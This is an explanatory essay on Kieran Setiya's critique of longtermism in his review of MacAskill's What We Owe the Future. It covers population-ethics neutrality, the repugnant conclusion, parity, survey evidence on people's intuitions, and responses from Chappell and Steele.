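# Kieran Setiya's critique of longtermism in his review of What We Owe the Future

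## What does Setiya object to in What We Owe the Future?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defended it for general readers in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing among other things that human extinction would be far worse than even a vast disaster with survivors, because extinction would prevent so many future people from being born. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, his August 2022 review for *Boston Review*, Kieran Setiya replied that MacAskill's case rests on "contentious, counterintuitive claims" about the value of bringing people into existence. He mainly objects to the claim that adding another happy person makes the world better, other things equal.

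Setiya is a professor of philosophy at MIT who works on ethics and related questions about human agency and knowledge. His books for a wider public include *Midlife* and *Life Is Hard*, which apply philosophy to ordinary troubles.

### From three premises to a big future

MacAskill is a leading figure in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He starts from three premises, which Julian Baggini quotes in his review, *Save the Children's Children*: future people count morally, there could be a lot of them, and people alive today can make their lives go better. Setiya does not object to the premises as stated, and thinks most people who worry about climate change would accept them. He is surprised by MacAskill's conclusion that we should do what we can to ensure that "future civilization will be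 big."

To argue from improving future people's lives to creating more future people, MacAskill needs a claim from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes that differ in who exists and how many people exist. In a passage reproduced by Crooked Timber (2023), an academic group blog, he acknowledges that longtermists cannot do without population ethics, because so much of how they judge the end of civilisation depends on it.

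On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. The reviewer for City Journal pictures MacAskill's goal as maximising the area under a line on a graph, with time along the bottom and the quality of human life up the side. Preventing extinction makes the line longer, and improving the course of civilisation makes it higher. An extra century of happy people and a cure for a disease both add area.

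Setiya's alternative is neutrality, the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 slogan for the idea was that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, applies a restricted form of neutrality to human extinction. On this position, extinction makes things neither better nor worse, other things equal, and what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. The condition "other things equal" is important because an extinction that kills eight billion people is terrible for them. Defenders of neutrality can accept this, but they deny that the absence of future people is a further loss.

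### The arithmetic

The new "moral mathematics" of Setiya's title is a calculation of expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people counts the same as saving ten for certain.

Setiya supposes that humanity lasts another million years, which is typical for a mammalian species, at a tenth of its present size. That means about 800 million people alive at any time, or 800 trillion years of human life. If each person lives for about a century, the total comes to 8 trillion people, a thousand for every person now living. MacAskill's own sum, in What We Owe the Future's *End Notes*, starts from 775 million people and reaches 775 trillion life-years, so the two agree. (Setiya does slip on a smaller figure. He says that the living make up roughly 15 percent of all the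 humans there have ever been, where MacAskill's notes give 7 percent by headcount. Nothing in the argument depends on it.)

Suppose that someone can either save a million people today or reduce the probability of extinction by 0.0001 percent, which is one in a million. One millionth of 8 trillion is 8 million, so the second option saves eight times as many lives in expectation. It would still save more if the reduction in risk were only one in seven million. Setiya concludes that on this reasoning one should let the million die. Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022) summarises a talk that December in which he repeated the point, saying that "tiny chances of extinction swamp the moral mathematics."

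The comparison depends on what counts as "saving" a life. Rescuing a drowning person prevents a death, but nearly all of the 8 trillion people in the calculation would otherwise never exist. If we count only the 8 billion people already alive, a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction saves 8,000 of them in expectation, and helping the million people in front of us saves more than a hundred times as many. The probabilities are the same in both versions, but leaving out possible people reduces the expected number saved by a factor of a thousand. Setiya states his objection as a conditional, in a passage that Katie Steele (2022) quotes in *Neutrality about creating good lives*: "if neutrality is right, the longtermist's mathematics rest on a mistake." Most of the philosophical dispute over the review concerns whether neutrality is right.

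### Why rejecting utilitarianism is not enough

Utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, requires everyone to maximise expected total well-being. Setiya points out that it forbids people to give their own children's interests more weight than a stranger's. It also requires us to kill a million people if doing so would cut the risk of extinction by 0.0001 percent, with no other bad effects. A reader might think these results show that utilitarianism is false, and that this is enough to dismiss the argument based on the 8 trillion figure.

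MacAskill's argument does not depend on utilitarianism. Effective altruists can accept that people have rights, and that we may favour ourselves and those we love. Setiya calls this a "bounded altruism". Giving What We Can, the organisation that MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord helped to found in 2009, encourages people to pledge at least 10 percent of their income to charitable causes, and leaves them free to spend the rest as they like. But MacAskill thinks that donors should reason as utilitarians do about the money they pledge, adding up benefits, subtracting harms and weighing the odds.

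Suppose a donor can either save one child's life for certain or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. If the donor counts 8 trillion future people, the second gift is worth eight lives. The usual objections to utilitarianism don't apply, since nobody's rights are at stake and the donor gives up nothing extra. Setiya allows that even if total well-being is not the whole of ethics, it looks like a vital part of the ethics of helping others, and the others who might exist in the future vastly outnumber us. He therefore objects to the value placed on possible people, because an objection to utilitarianism as a complete morality would leave the donor's calculation unchanged.

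### Peace, near-extinction and extinction

Setiya illustrates the disagreement by comparing three outcomes: world peace, the death of 99 percent of the world's population, and human extinction. Most of us agree that peace is the best of these and extinction the worst. In the passage that Steele quotes, Setiya says that many people would see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two, and that the longtermist disagrees.

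The example comes from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) launched population ethics as a field. According to an essay on Ord's work in The New York Review of Books, Parfit's version compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. He guessed that most people would think the step from peace to the first war was the larger one. He thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was "very much greater", because killing the last one percent would destroy humanity's entire future.

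If 99 percent of the 8 billion people alive died, 7.92 billion would die and 80 million would survive. Extinction would kill those 80 million as well. If we count only deaths, the first loss is 99 times as large as the additional loss from extinction. The longtermist also counts the survivors' descendants, who number 8 trillion on Setiya's figures, and this makes the additional loss about a thousand times as large as the first. A slow recovery hardly changes this. If the Earth stayed almost empty for a thousand years before the population recovered, about 8 billion people would go unborn, which is 0.1 percent of the total. The longtermist can therefore regard the death of nearly everyone as, in Setiya's phrase, "a temporary loss of population".

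Setiya and Parfit agree about what most people think, and there is evidence that they are right. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted humanity to prevent extinction, but did not think it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction catastrophes that allow recovery. More of them thought extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, which makes it harder to read the main result as popular support for neutrality. People do seem to see something special in the loss of a whole species, but the thought of billions of human deaths may distract them from it. Parfit knew he was in the minority and thought the majority mistaken, so a survey cannot settle whether he was right.

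### Nuclear war and fifteen degrees

Setiya's second complaint is about facts as well as values. "What is most alarming in his approach is how little he is alarmed", he writes of MacAskill, in a passage Doug Belshaw reprints in his blog post *Population ethics*. MacAskill commissioned a study which concluded that society would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed 99 percent of us. MacAskill is also upbeat, Setiya says, about humanity's chances of surviving seven degrees of warming or more, and contends that even at fifteen degrees the heat "would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions."

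The discussion here mixes the question of whether humanity would survive such an event with the question of how bad the event would be. The first is a matter for climate scientists, agronomists and historians, but nobody can answer the second from the odds of survival.

MacAskill makes a reasonable case that humanity could survive a nuclear war. His notes in What We Owe the Future cite an estimate of 51 million deaths from an all-out war between Russia and NATO, so the loss of 99 percent of humanity is a worst case, not a forecast. That loss would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Australian farms produce roughly six times the calories that Australians eat, and countries with no nuclear-armed allies have at least 230,000 libraries. MacAskill also reports a good objection from Matthew van der Merwe, that a world that has crashed to 80 million people may be in far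 worse shape than one that has grown to that number, just as 20 kilograms is a healthy weight for a six-year-old but fatal for a grown man. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord puts the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term prospects this century at one in a thousand, and gives climate change the same odds.

Setiya mistakenly says that the world was last six degrees hotter than its preindustrial level 251 million years ago, during the Permian-Triassic extinction, when more than 90 percent of species died out. The date of the extinction is about right, but the world has been that hot since. In the early Eocene, roughly 56 to 48 million years ago, the global average was probably ten degrees or more above the preindustrial level, and mammals, including early primates, spread across the northern continents. So six degrees of warming does not by itself cause a mass extinction.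 This is only limited comfort, however, because the Eocene's warmth built up over thousands to millions of years, and there were no people then who depended on crops.

Setiya's other authority is the journalist Mark Lynas, whose book *Our Final Warning* describes oceans without oxygen and roving firestorms at six degrees. Lynas is not a reliable guide to the research. *A review of Our Final Warning*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks him against the papers he cites. Lynas reports that Canadian wheat, canola and maize will all decline once warming passes 2.5 degrees, but the reviewer found that the cited study does not show all three declining even at 3 degrees. Researchers who wrote another of the papers told the reviewer that Lynas's reading of it was "definitely not correct".

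MacAskill's claim about crops concerns only whether heat would kill them. He says in a note to What We Owe the Future that the major food crops die at temperatures between forty and fifty degrees Celsius, and that with fifteen degrees of warming parts of the tropics would exceed that limit for some of the year, while North America, Europe and China would not. That leaves open how much grain the surviving plants would yield, whether the rain would come, and whether anyone could work in the fields. MacAskill also goes further than the note: Freethought Blogs' *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) quotes the critic Émile P. Torres, who reports MacAskill's "best guess" that global agriculture would survive. But by MacAskill's own account most research on climate impacts looks at four to five degrees, so a guess about fifteen rests on little research. Warming of fifteen degrees is also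 unlikely. The formula in his notes gives about six degrees, and nine at the upper end, for burning all the fossil fuels he thinks recoverable. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* gives 2.7 degrees by 2100 as the most likely result of current policy.

It would be unfair to call MacAskill indifferent to how bad these events would be. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report on the book's website, describes flooding in Asia, drought, heat stress in the tropics, and millions of deaths from air pollution caused by fossil fuels. In *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), MacAskill called moving off carbon a "win-win for both the near and the long term."

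Setiya's worry still applies, because it concerns how much such harms weigh against extinction. If warming killed a billion people but civilisation survived, those deaths would be as bad as a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction when 8 trillion future lives are counted, compared with a one-in-eight chance when only people alive today are counted.

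## Does creating happy people make the world better?

If each additional happy person makes the world better, then, in Steele's formulation, any population of people living good lives is worse than some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living, all else being equal. Parfit named this implication the repugnant conclusion, and it is Setiya's main reason for rejecting the total view.

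### The repugnant conclusion

In this example, a life at welfare zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. World A contains 10 billion people at welfare 100, for a total of 1 trillion units. World Z contains 2 trillion people at welfare 1, whose lives hold only slightly more good than bad. Its total is 2 trillion units, so on the total view Z is twice as good as A. However high welfare in A is, a large enough population at welfare 1 would have a higher total. If the people in A were at welfare 1,000, their total would be 10 trillion units, and a little over 10 trillion people at welfare 1 would exceed it.

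Neutrality rules out the conclusion that Z is better than A. Suppose the 10 billion people in A also exist in Z, with their welfare cut from 100 to 1, and imagine a third world, B, which contains only those 10 billion people at welfare 1. A is better than B because everyone in B is better off in A. So if Z were better than A, it would also be better than B. But Z is just B with 1.99 trillion extra people whose lives are worth living, and according to neutrality, adding them doesn't make the world better. Z is therefore not better than B, so it can't be better than A.

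The repugnant conclusion is a reason to reject the total view, but a weaker reason to accept neutrality, because other theories avoid it too. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell complains that Setiya offers readers "a false choice" between the two. Suppose we subtract a threshold of 10 from each person's welfare before adding up the total. World A then scores 900 billion, and Z scores minus 18 trillion. A future of 8 trillion people at welfare 50 would still score 320 trillion, so a longtermist could adopt the threshold and still assign enormous value to the future. The threshold has its own ugly consequence, since adding someone at welfare 5 would make the world worse even though that person's life is worth living. Still, Setiya needs some support for neutrality beyond the total view's failings.

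### The childless couple

The best support comes from ordinary decisions about children. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* recounts the philosopher John Broome's example of a couple who stay childless because they think their own lives will go better that way. Many people think the couple do nothing wrong, and that the child's possible happiness gave them no moral reason to have a child, not even a slight one outweighed by their own interests.

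Most of us see a strong reason not to have a child whose life would be dreadful. Broome therefore describes neutrality as covering a range of welfare levels. The range has a lower limit, and it may also have an upper limit, above which a life would be so good that adding it would improve the world.

Chappell thinks we can explain the couple's freedom without neutrality. You may keep both your kidneys even if a stranger needs one, and nobody infers that the stranger's life has no value. Similarly, a couple might be free to remain childless even if having a happy child would have made the world better. But the stranger exists and will suffer or die without the kidney, whereas a child who is never conceived isn't deprived of anything, and for defenders of neutrality that difference is what matters.

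### The child with migraines

MacAskill's argument against neutrality also uses the example of a couple. Wolfendale (2022) describes it in *practical reasoning*, a series of posts attacking the argument. The woman has a vitamin deficiency, and any child she conceives before taking supplements will have migraines. The couple can have no child, have a child now who will have migraines, or wait and have one who won't.

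If both possible children would have good lives, then according to MacAskill, neutrality implies that having the child with migraines is exactly as good as having no child, and so is having the healthy child. Two things that are each equal to a third are equal to each other, so the two outcomes would be equally good. But it is clearly better to wait and have the healthy child, so MacAskill concludes that neutrality must be false.

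The example is well chosen because even if waiting to conceive is better, it isn't better for either of the couple's possible children. A child conceived later would grow from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different person. The child with migraines could not have been born without them, and would have a good life anyway.

Setiya replies that neutrality does not make the outcomes equal. He thinks that if the child's life would be good enough, parenthood and childlessness are on a par for the couple, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. He compares this to choosing a career. Being a philosopher is on a par with being a poet, but it doesn't follow that being a philosopher is equally good whatever the pay.

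Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the idea of parity. Yeoh (2024), in *Ruth Chang*, introduces it as a challenge to the usual assumption that one option must be better than another, worse, or equal to it. A small pay rise shows why we might need a fourth possibility. Suppose you are torn between the two careers, and the philosophy department adds $1,000 a year to its offer. The new offer is plainly better than the old one, so if the careers had been exactly equal, philosophy would now be the better choice. But you are probably still torn, which suggests that the careers were not equal.

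The migraine case has the same structure. Staying childless corresponds to poetry, the child with migraines to the first philosophy offer, and the healthy child to the improved one. Having the healthy child is better than having the child with migraines, but both are on a par with having no child. Steele gives a numerical example in which a third person, at welfare 4 or 5, is added to a world of two people at welfare 2 and 3. Each larger world can be neither better nor worse than the original, and the one with the person at 5 can still be better than the one with the person at 4.

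### Is parity transitive?

A commenter on Chappell's post objected that Setiya's reply "completely ignores that this view violates transitivity". A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" and "exactly as good as" are both transitive. Chappell rejects neutrality, but he answered, "in fairness to Setiya", that the whole point of parity is that it is not meant to be transitive.

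Chappell is right about this. "Within a mile of" isn't transitive either, since two houses can each be within a mile of a station but more than a mile apart. Setiya can also keep the transitivity of "better than". He ranks the healthy child above the child with migraines, but neither above or below childlessness, so his ranking isn't circular.

Sequences of choices still pose a difficulty. A couple who plan to wait and have the healthy child might decide to have no child instead, since the two options are on a par. They might then decide to conceive at once, because having a child with migraines is also on a par with having none. They would have exchanged a better outcome for a worse one in two steps, neither of which looked like a mistake. Anyone who believes in parity has to respond to this, perhaps by saying that people should keep in mind the options they have already passed up. But the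 same can happen with careers, so it is a difficulty for parity in general and gives no special reason to doubt neutrality.

Wolfendale answers MacAskill without using parity. If the couple have a child, they should conceive it so as to avoid the migraines, but this conditional obligation doesn't determine whether they should have a child. That seems sufficient as advice to the couple, but MacAskill is asking which outcomes are better, and an obligation that applies only to people who have decided to become parents doesn't settle that. Setiya addresses MacAskill's question directly, because he accepts that we can compare outcomes and disputes only the claim that they are equal.

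MacAskill makes a related argument about climate policy. Small changes in when people conceive change who is born, so a serious policy would eventually lead to a different set of people. If an outcome can be better only by being better for particular people, the policy doesn't make the distant future better. Wolfendale replies that we can have duties to "those that come after us", whoever they turn out to be. Parity is also compatible with preferring the cooler future, at least where both futures contain the same number of people. The answer is less clear when the policy also changes the number of people.

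### What the career comparison leaves open

Setiya's reply defeats the migraine argument, but it doesn't show that creating a happy person is on a par with not creating one. Careers in philosophy and poetry might be on a par because they offer different kinds of achievement, with no obvious rate of exchange between them. But a world with an extra happy person differs from the world without that person only in having one more life of a familiar kind. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that a difference in the number of people alone does not prevent us from measuring two populations' values on a single scale. Setiya's comparison with careers does not answer this argument.

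The comparison also fails when the improvements are large. An extra $1,000 may leave you torn between philosophy and poetry, but an extra $10 million probably won't. If children were like careers, a sufficiently wonderful life would be better than no life, so neutrality would have an upper limit. A longtermist who expects people in the distant future to live far better than we do could then argue that many of their lives would exceed that limit and make the world better. To rule this out, Setiya must hold that adding a person is never an improvement, however happy that person would be. That view may be correct, but the comparison with careers gives us no reason to believe it.

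### Being glad that someone exists

Parents are usually glad that their children exist, and most of us are glad that we do. Setiya denies that it follows that our births made the world better. In a passage that City Journal quotes, he writes that once someone is born "you should welcome their existence as a good thing", but that you need not have thought beforehand that their coming into existence would be an improvement.

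Setiya had discussed a similar case in *The Ethics of Existence* (2014). He asks what you should do if a doctor tells you that any child you conceive in the next two months will have a serious, incurable disability. People with the disability regard their lives as good and happy and do not regret existing, though they face hardships they would rather have avoided. You have no urgent reason to have a child now, and waiting won't affect how many children you eventually have.

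Most people would presumably say that you should wait. If you don't, you will still love the child you have, and you needn't wish that you had a different one. This supports part of Setiya's argument, because your gladness afterwards is no evidence that you chose the better outcome. But the example only compares one child with another. You could think that waiting would have been better and also that having either child was better than having none.

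The City Journal reviewer presses this point by asking how adding something good, "without even pairing it with anything bad", could fail to be an improvement. Every actual life includes something bad, and Setiya writes in *Creation* that parents give their children the gift of life but also impose "terrible costs" on them. But the reviewer could ask the same question about lives that are good on balance, and Setiya would need to answer it.

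One possible answer is that happiness is a conditional good, good only on the condition that someone exists to enjoy it. Similarly, it is good to keep a promise you have made, but you don't improve the world by making promises just to keep them. Breaking a promise is bad, though, which is a reason not to make one you will break. On this model we have reason to make people happy if they exist, no reason to create them for the sake of their happiness, and good reason not to create people who will be miserable. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* uses conditional goods to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than never existing while a happy life is not better. So the reviewer's question has a coherent answer, but whether it is right depends on whether a happy life is like a kept promise, and many people will feel that it is worth much more.

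The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is one of them. He imagines a man named Wilbur whose machine can create people and show him in advance the lives they would lead. Wilbur can spend a few tedious hours creating Carlsmith or take a pleasant walk to a café. If Wilbur gave up the walk, Carlsmith would thank him as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and would offer to pay him. Carlsmith then imagines operating the machine himself. He looks into the life of a possible man called Michael, who would fall in love, raise children and die grateful for all of it. Carlsmith does not feel neutral about whether to create Michael, and thinks he should treat Michael as he would want Wilbur to treat him.

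Setiya can accept Carlsmith's gratitude to Wilbur, since Carlsmith feels it only once he exists. A common objection to Carlsmith is that existing can't be better for someone than not existing, because if they didn't exist, there would be nobody for whom that was worse. Carlsmith replies that Wilbur might have done something good for him even if existing wasn't better for him than not existing.

The second half of the thought experiment is a bigger problem for Setiya. Carlsmith considers Michael before Michael exists, which is when Setiya says we needn't see an improvement, yet Carlsmith sees one. A defender of neutrality might suspect that the machine influences his reaction, because after watching Michael's whole life it is hard not to think of him as somebody already waiting to be let in, who will lose everything if Carlsmith goes for his walk. But this doesn't prove that Carlsmith is confused,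 and people who share his reaction have some evidence against neutrality.

### Is neutrality common sense?

Setiya, as quoted by Steele, writes that the truth about how much weight to give small risks of extinction is "much closer to common sense" than MacAskill would have us believe. He also describes MacAskill's claims in population ethics as "counterintuitive", and psychologists have studied whether most people agree.

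In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. In one of them, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 for the worst suffering to +100 for the greatest bliss. They then rated how the world would compare if it had one more person in it, from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"), with 4 meaning "equally good".

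Participants gave an average rating of 5.06 to adding a person at +100, 3.08 to adding one at −100, and 4.23 to adding one at 0. The happy and unhappy person made about the same amount of difference, though the researchers had expected the unhappy one to make more. The rating for the person at 0 is odd on the total view, since that person adds no welfare.

Participants may have been thinking about the effect on everyone else, since a blissful newcomer might cheer up a million people who are neither happy nor unhappy. In response, Caviola points to a second experiment, for which the researchers recruited 402 Americans. The world in this experiment began either empty or with 10 billion neutral people. Participants again rated adding a happy person as better and adding an unhappy person as worse, and their ratings were further apart for the empty world, where there was nobody else to affect.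 This is a good answer, but it requires participants to imagine one person living alone in perfect bliss, and some may have assumed that the person had company.

The averages also don't show how many people disagreed. If 47 percent of participants in the first experiment had answered "equally good" and all the others had chosen 6, the average and spread would have been almost exactly what the researchers found. The scale had no option for parity, so someone who accepted Setiya's view would probably have chosen the midpoint.

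Earlier surveys by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, gave mixed results. In one, nearly 75 percent of participants thought that the possible happiness and the possible suffering of a future child were both morally relevant to a couple deciding whether to have another child. Only 15 percent thought that suffering alone was relevant, the answer we would expect from someone neutral about happy lives. In another survey, only 35 percent thought a larger population was better than a smaller one when the lives in both were good, and 46 percent thought so when the lives were excellent. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so these figures may understate how many people value extra happy lives for their own sake.

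The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, asked two experts to assess the experiments. One of them, Stijn Bruers, had only "weak confidence" in the finding that people reject neutrality, according to The Unjournal's founder, David Reinstein. Bruers suspects that people's answers depend on which options they are given, and that more people might favour neutrality if they saw that it could help avoid the repugnant conclusion. The other evaluator worried that the researchers had forced participants to think in utilitarian terms and excluded those who wouldn't accept utilitarian assumptions. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none.

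The evidence is thin, but it leans against the idea that most people are neutral about happy lives. It still fits quite well with the ordinary view of the childless couple, because participants rated worlds and were not asked whether a couple who could have a happy child ought to do so. Someone can think the child would make the world slightly better and still regard the decision as entirely the couple's own.

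## What does neutrality cost?

Setiya rejects the total view because it implies the repugnant conclusion. Chappell complains that Setiya says nothing about neutrality's unwelcome implications, some of which Chappell finds far more repugnant. For example, if adding happy people never makes the world better, then utopia is no better than a barren rock, since they differ only in that utopia contains a great many happy people.

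This implication concerns a choice made before anybody exists. Once there was a utopia, a defender of neutrality could condemn anyone who destroyed it, because its inhabitants would lose their lives. Setiya can't soften the implication further by appealing to the fact that parity isn't transitive. An empty rock could be on a par with a rock that has one happy person on it, and that rock on a par with one that has two, without the empty rock being on a par with a rock that has a trillion. But Setiya thinks that even the longtermist's trillions of lives wouldn't improve the world. He therefore has to accept the implication, and can add only that nobody on the empty rock is missing anything.

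### A good enough party

Suppose 8 billion people are alive at welfare 50, and 8 trillion more will follow them at the same level. The 8 billion could instead hold a party that raises their welfare to 51, have no children, and die peacefully in old age. According to Chappell, neutrality implies that a good enough party would more than make up for the absence of all those later people.

That follows if only the interests of existing people count, because they gain from the party, but it doesn't follow if Setiya is right about parity. Dying out without a party is on a par with the long future, and dying out with a party is better than dying out without one. But the party, like the $1,000 pay rise, may be too small an improvement to make dying out better than the long future, so the two may still be on a par. Setiya can't say that the long future is better than dying out with a party, though,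 because it would then also be better than dying out without one, which neutrality rules out.

One precise version of neutrality treats every welfare level in the neutral range as a possible threshold. For each threshold, we subtract it from each person's welfare and add up the results. One world is better than another if its total is higher whichever threshold we use. If which world has the higher total depends on the threshold, neither is better. Zero is one of the thresholds, and it gives the total view's ranking, so extinction after the party can be better than the future on this version only if it is also better on the total view. That would take a gain of more than 50,000 units per guest, a thousand times their initial welfare. So Chappell's objection applies to the total view as much as to this version of neutrality. Setiya should worry more about the weaker result that a future of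 8 trillion happy people is no better than extinction after a party that gives each guest one unit.

We may not mind humanity ending with our generation because we already get to live, so Chappell suggests imagining that Cleopatra had made her generation the last. A commenter on his post called this misleading because people who already exist struggle to imagine never having existed as anything but a kind of loss, whereas someone who never comes into existence loses nothing. The commenter thought you could enjoy your life very much and still not mind if an earlier generation had decided to be the last. Chappell answered that he was appealing to our gladness at having come into existence, not to our wish to stay alive. But Setiya already allows for that gladness, as he does for the gladness of parents. The Cleopatra example corrects for the bias of belonging to the last generation, but it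 biases us the other way by making us the people who would never have existed.

The commenter also objected to the word "extinguish". If the last members of a family choose not to have children, we wouldn't normally say they extinguished their lineage, because that suggests murder or forced sterilisation. Chappell replied that it is reasonable to expect the species to continue by default, and that extinction would extinguish the potential for future life even if everybody had come to expect it. The word matters less than the commenter's better point, which was that it is only in a world where nobody wants successors that neutrality straightforwardly implies we should have none. People plant trees, do research and build institutions partly because they expect others to come after them, and a party would have to make up for that as well. Chappell answered that a sufficiently good party might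 change what they want.

### Other ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion

Chappell thinks a satisfying theory would rank utopia above both the barren rock and the repugnant world Z. The total view ranks utopia above the rock but not above Z. He argues that neutrality ranks it above neither. In the earlier example, world A had 10 billion people at welfare 100 and Z had 2 trillion at welfare 1. Z scores higher with a threshold of zero and A scores higher with a threshold of 10, so under neutrality they are on a par. Someone who counts only the interests of people who exist either way can rank A above Z if the people in A also live in Z, but not if Z contains none of them.

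If parity between A and Z is good enough, a neutral range that runs only from 0 to 10 can secure it. Adding people at welfare 50 or 100 then improves the world, so utopia is better than the rock. Philosophers call this a critical-range view. Thornley objects in *Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that on such views, lives with nothing good or bad in them can neutralise real goodness. Suppose a new medicine raises the welfare of 8 billion people by 10 units each, while 10 billion other people come into existence and never wake up. With a threshold of 0 the world has gained 80 billion units, but with a threshold of 10 it has lost 20 billion, so the overall change isn't an improvement. If Setiya's neutral range has no upper limit, his view has the same problem in a more severe form.

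Chappell turns to variable value views to rank A above Z as well. On these views, extra lives add less value as the population grows. He also mentions perfectionism, which gives special weight to the excellent things in the best lives. A crude variable value view multiplies average welfare by the size of the population, but counts at most 100 billion people. A is then worth 1 trillion, and Z is worth 100 billion however large it gets. The drawback is that above 100 billion people only the average matters, so if 100 billion people were in torment at welfare −100, adding more people at −99 would make things better.

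This crude view also implies that adding 8 trillion people to the 8 billion now alive would make the world about twelve times as valuable, whereas the total view implies that it would be a thousand times as valuable. A reader could therefore reject neutrality in favor of one of Chappell's alternatives and still agree with Setiya that the longtermist's numbers are far too big.

Chappell has a more powerful argument about the length of a single life. If we simply add up welfare, a century at 100 units a year comes to 10,000 units, so a life at 1 unit a year would be better than that century if it lasted more than 10,000 years. That seems just as wrong as the repugnant conclusion. But we can't avoid it by being neutral about extra time, because then dying young would be harmless. Chappell argues that we need some other solution, and that once we have one we can use it for populations too.

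Chappell can grant that people who die young have lost something and people who are never conceived have not. He argues that we need a way to avoid drab but enormous totals whether or not we accept neutrality, so the wish to avoid them gives neutrality little support. If he is right, the case for neutrality has to rest on examples like the childless couple.

### Are these puzzles for everyone?

Another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Chappell's puzzles trouble only people who assume a single impartial ranking of worlds by welfare, defined in every context. The writer is happy to judge some concretely described worlds better than others, but sees no reason to believe in such a ranking. The writer also doesn't accept that welfare always comes in steps small enough to lead gradually from A to Z. Chappell asked whether this amounted to saying that we don't need ethical theory.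 He thinks that finding a way of making decisions that you are happy with is a different task from working out which choices are better and why.

Setiya could use part of this reply, since parity already leaves gaps in the ranking. But he also makes a general claim about extra lives, and such a claim can conflict with our judgments about particular cases even if we have no complete theory. Steele finds such a conflict using four worlds with at most three people in each.

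### Greedy neutrality

Steele, a professor of philosophy at the Australian National University, presented her argument in Stockholm in September 2022, a month after Setiya's review appeared. She develops the objection that neutral additions can cancel real gains or losses to other people, which Broome calls greedy neutrality. Her example comes from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The numbers below are welfare levels, and the names are added for convenience.

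| World | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

D and E differ only in whether Cat exists, and her life in E is worth living, so according to neutrality neither world is better. The same goes for F and G. But F is plausibly better than E, because it has more total welfare (9 units rather than 8) and the welfare is shared equally.

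Suppose we move from D to F, so that Bob loses a unit and Cat comes into existence. If Bob had simply lost a unit, the world would have become worse. But F can't be worse than D. F is better than E, so D would then be better than E too, which is inconsistent with neutrality. Adding Cat has therefore cancelled Bob's loss.

Gains disappear in the same way. If we move from G to E, Bob gains a unit and Cat comes into existence with a life worth living. Yet E can't be better than G. If it were, F would be better than G too, because F is better than E. If adding Cat is neutral, one would expect the change to be good because it is good for Bob.

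Broome applied the point to climate change, which will probably change the size of the population greatly. If that change is neutral, he argued, we must conclude that "global warming is probably not bad, but neutral." Steele thinks Broome assumes an especially greedy version of neutrality, one that compares outcomes only by how they affect particular people. If we instead add up everyone's welfare when comparing populations of the same size, extra lives can cancel a loss only if they contain enough welfare between them, as trillions of future lives would.

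This affects the choice between saving a million people now and slightly reducing the risk of extinction. If neutrality is right, the extra lives expected from reducing the risk don't outweigh the million deaths. But they may still offset those deaths, in which case saving the million isn't better either. Steele concludes that even if we accept neutrality, "our predictions about future persons matter morally" when we decide how to treat people alive today.

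### Is peace better than extinction?

Setiya ranks peace first, near-extinction second, and extinction last. Neutrality lets him deny that extinction is enormously worse than near-extinction. But Steele points out that peace and extinction are then plausibly incommensurable as well, even though peace is far better for everyone alive and the people who come later have excellent lives.

Suppose that with peace, the present 8 billion people have welfare 50, and 8 trillion people follow at the same level. With extinction, the present population has welfare 10 and nobody follows. In a third history, the present population also has welfare 10, but 8 trillion people follow at welfare 50.05. The third history is slightly better than peace if we add up welfare, because the present generation has 320 billion units less and later generations have 400 billion more. But it differs from extinction only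 by the addition of happy people, so it isn't better than extinction. Peace is worse than the third history, so peace can't be better than extinction either.

This result is awkward for someone who thinks the truth is close to common sense. Steele suggests that the cancelling of gains is the most disturbing thing about neutrality, and it is a particular problem for Setiya because he needs a neutral range with no upper limit. Without a limit, one extra person can cancel any gain. Suppose a treatment raises the welfare of all 8 billion people by 10 units, and one extra child is born with a moderately good life. If the child's welfare could be more than 80 billion units higher, a world with that ecstatic child and no treatment would have more total welfare than the treated world with the ordinary child. Adding the ecstatic child to the untreated world would still be neutral, so the treatment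 and the ordinary child together can't make that world better. Setiya could deny that any life could be so good, or that one person's bliss could outweigh benefits to billions. But he would then need a different way of comparing populations of the same size.

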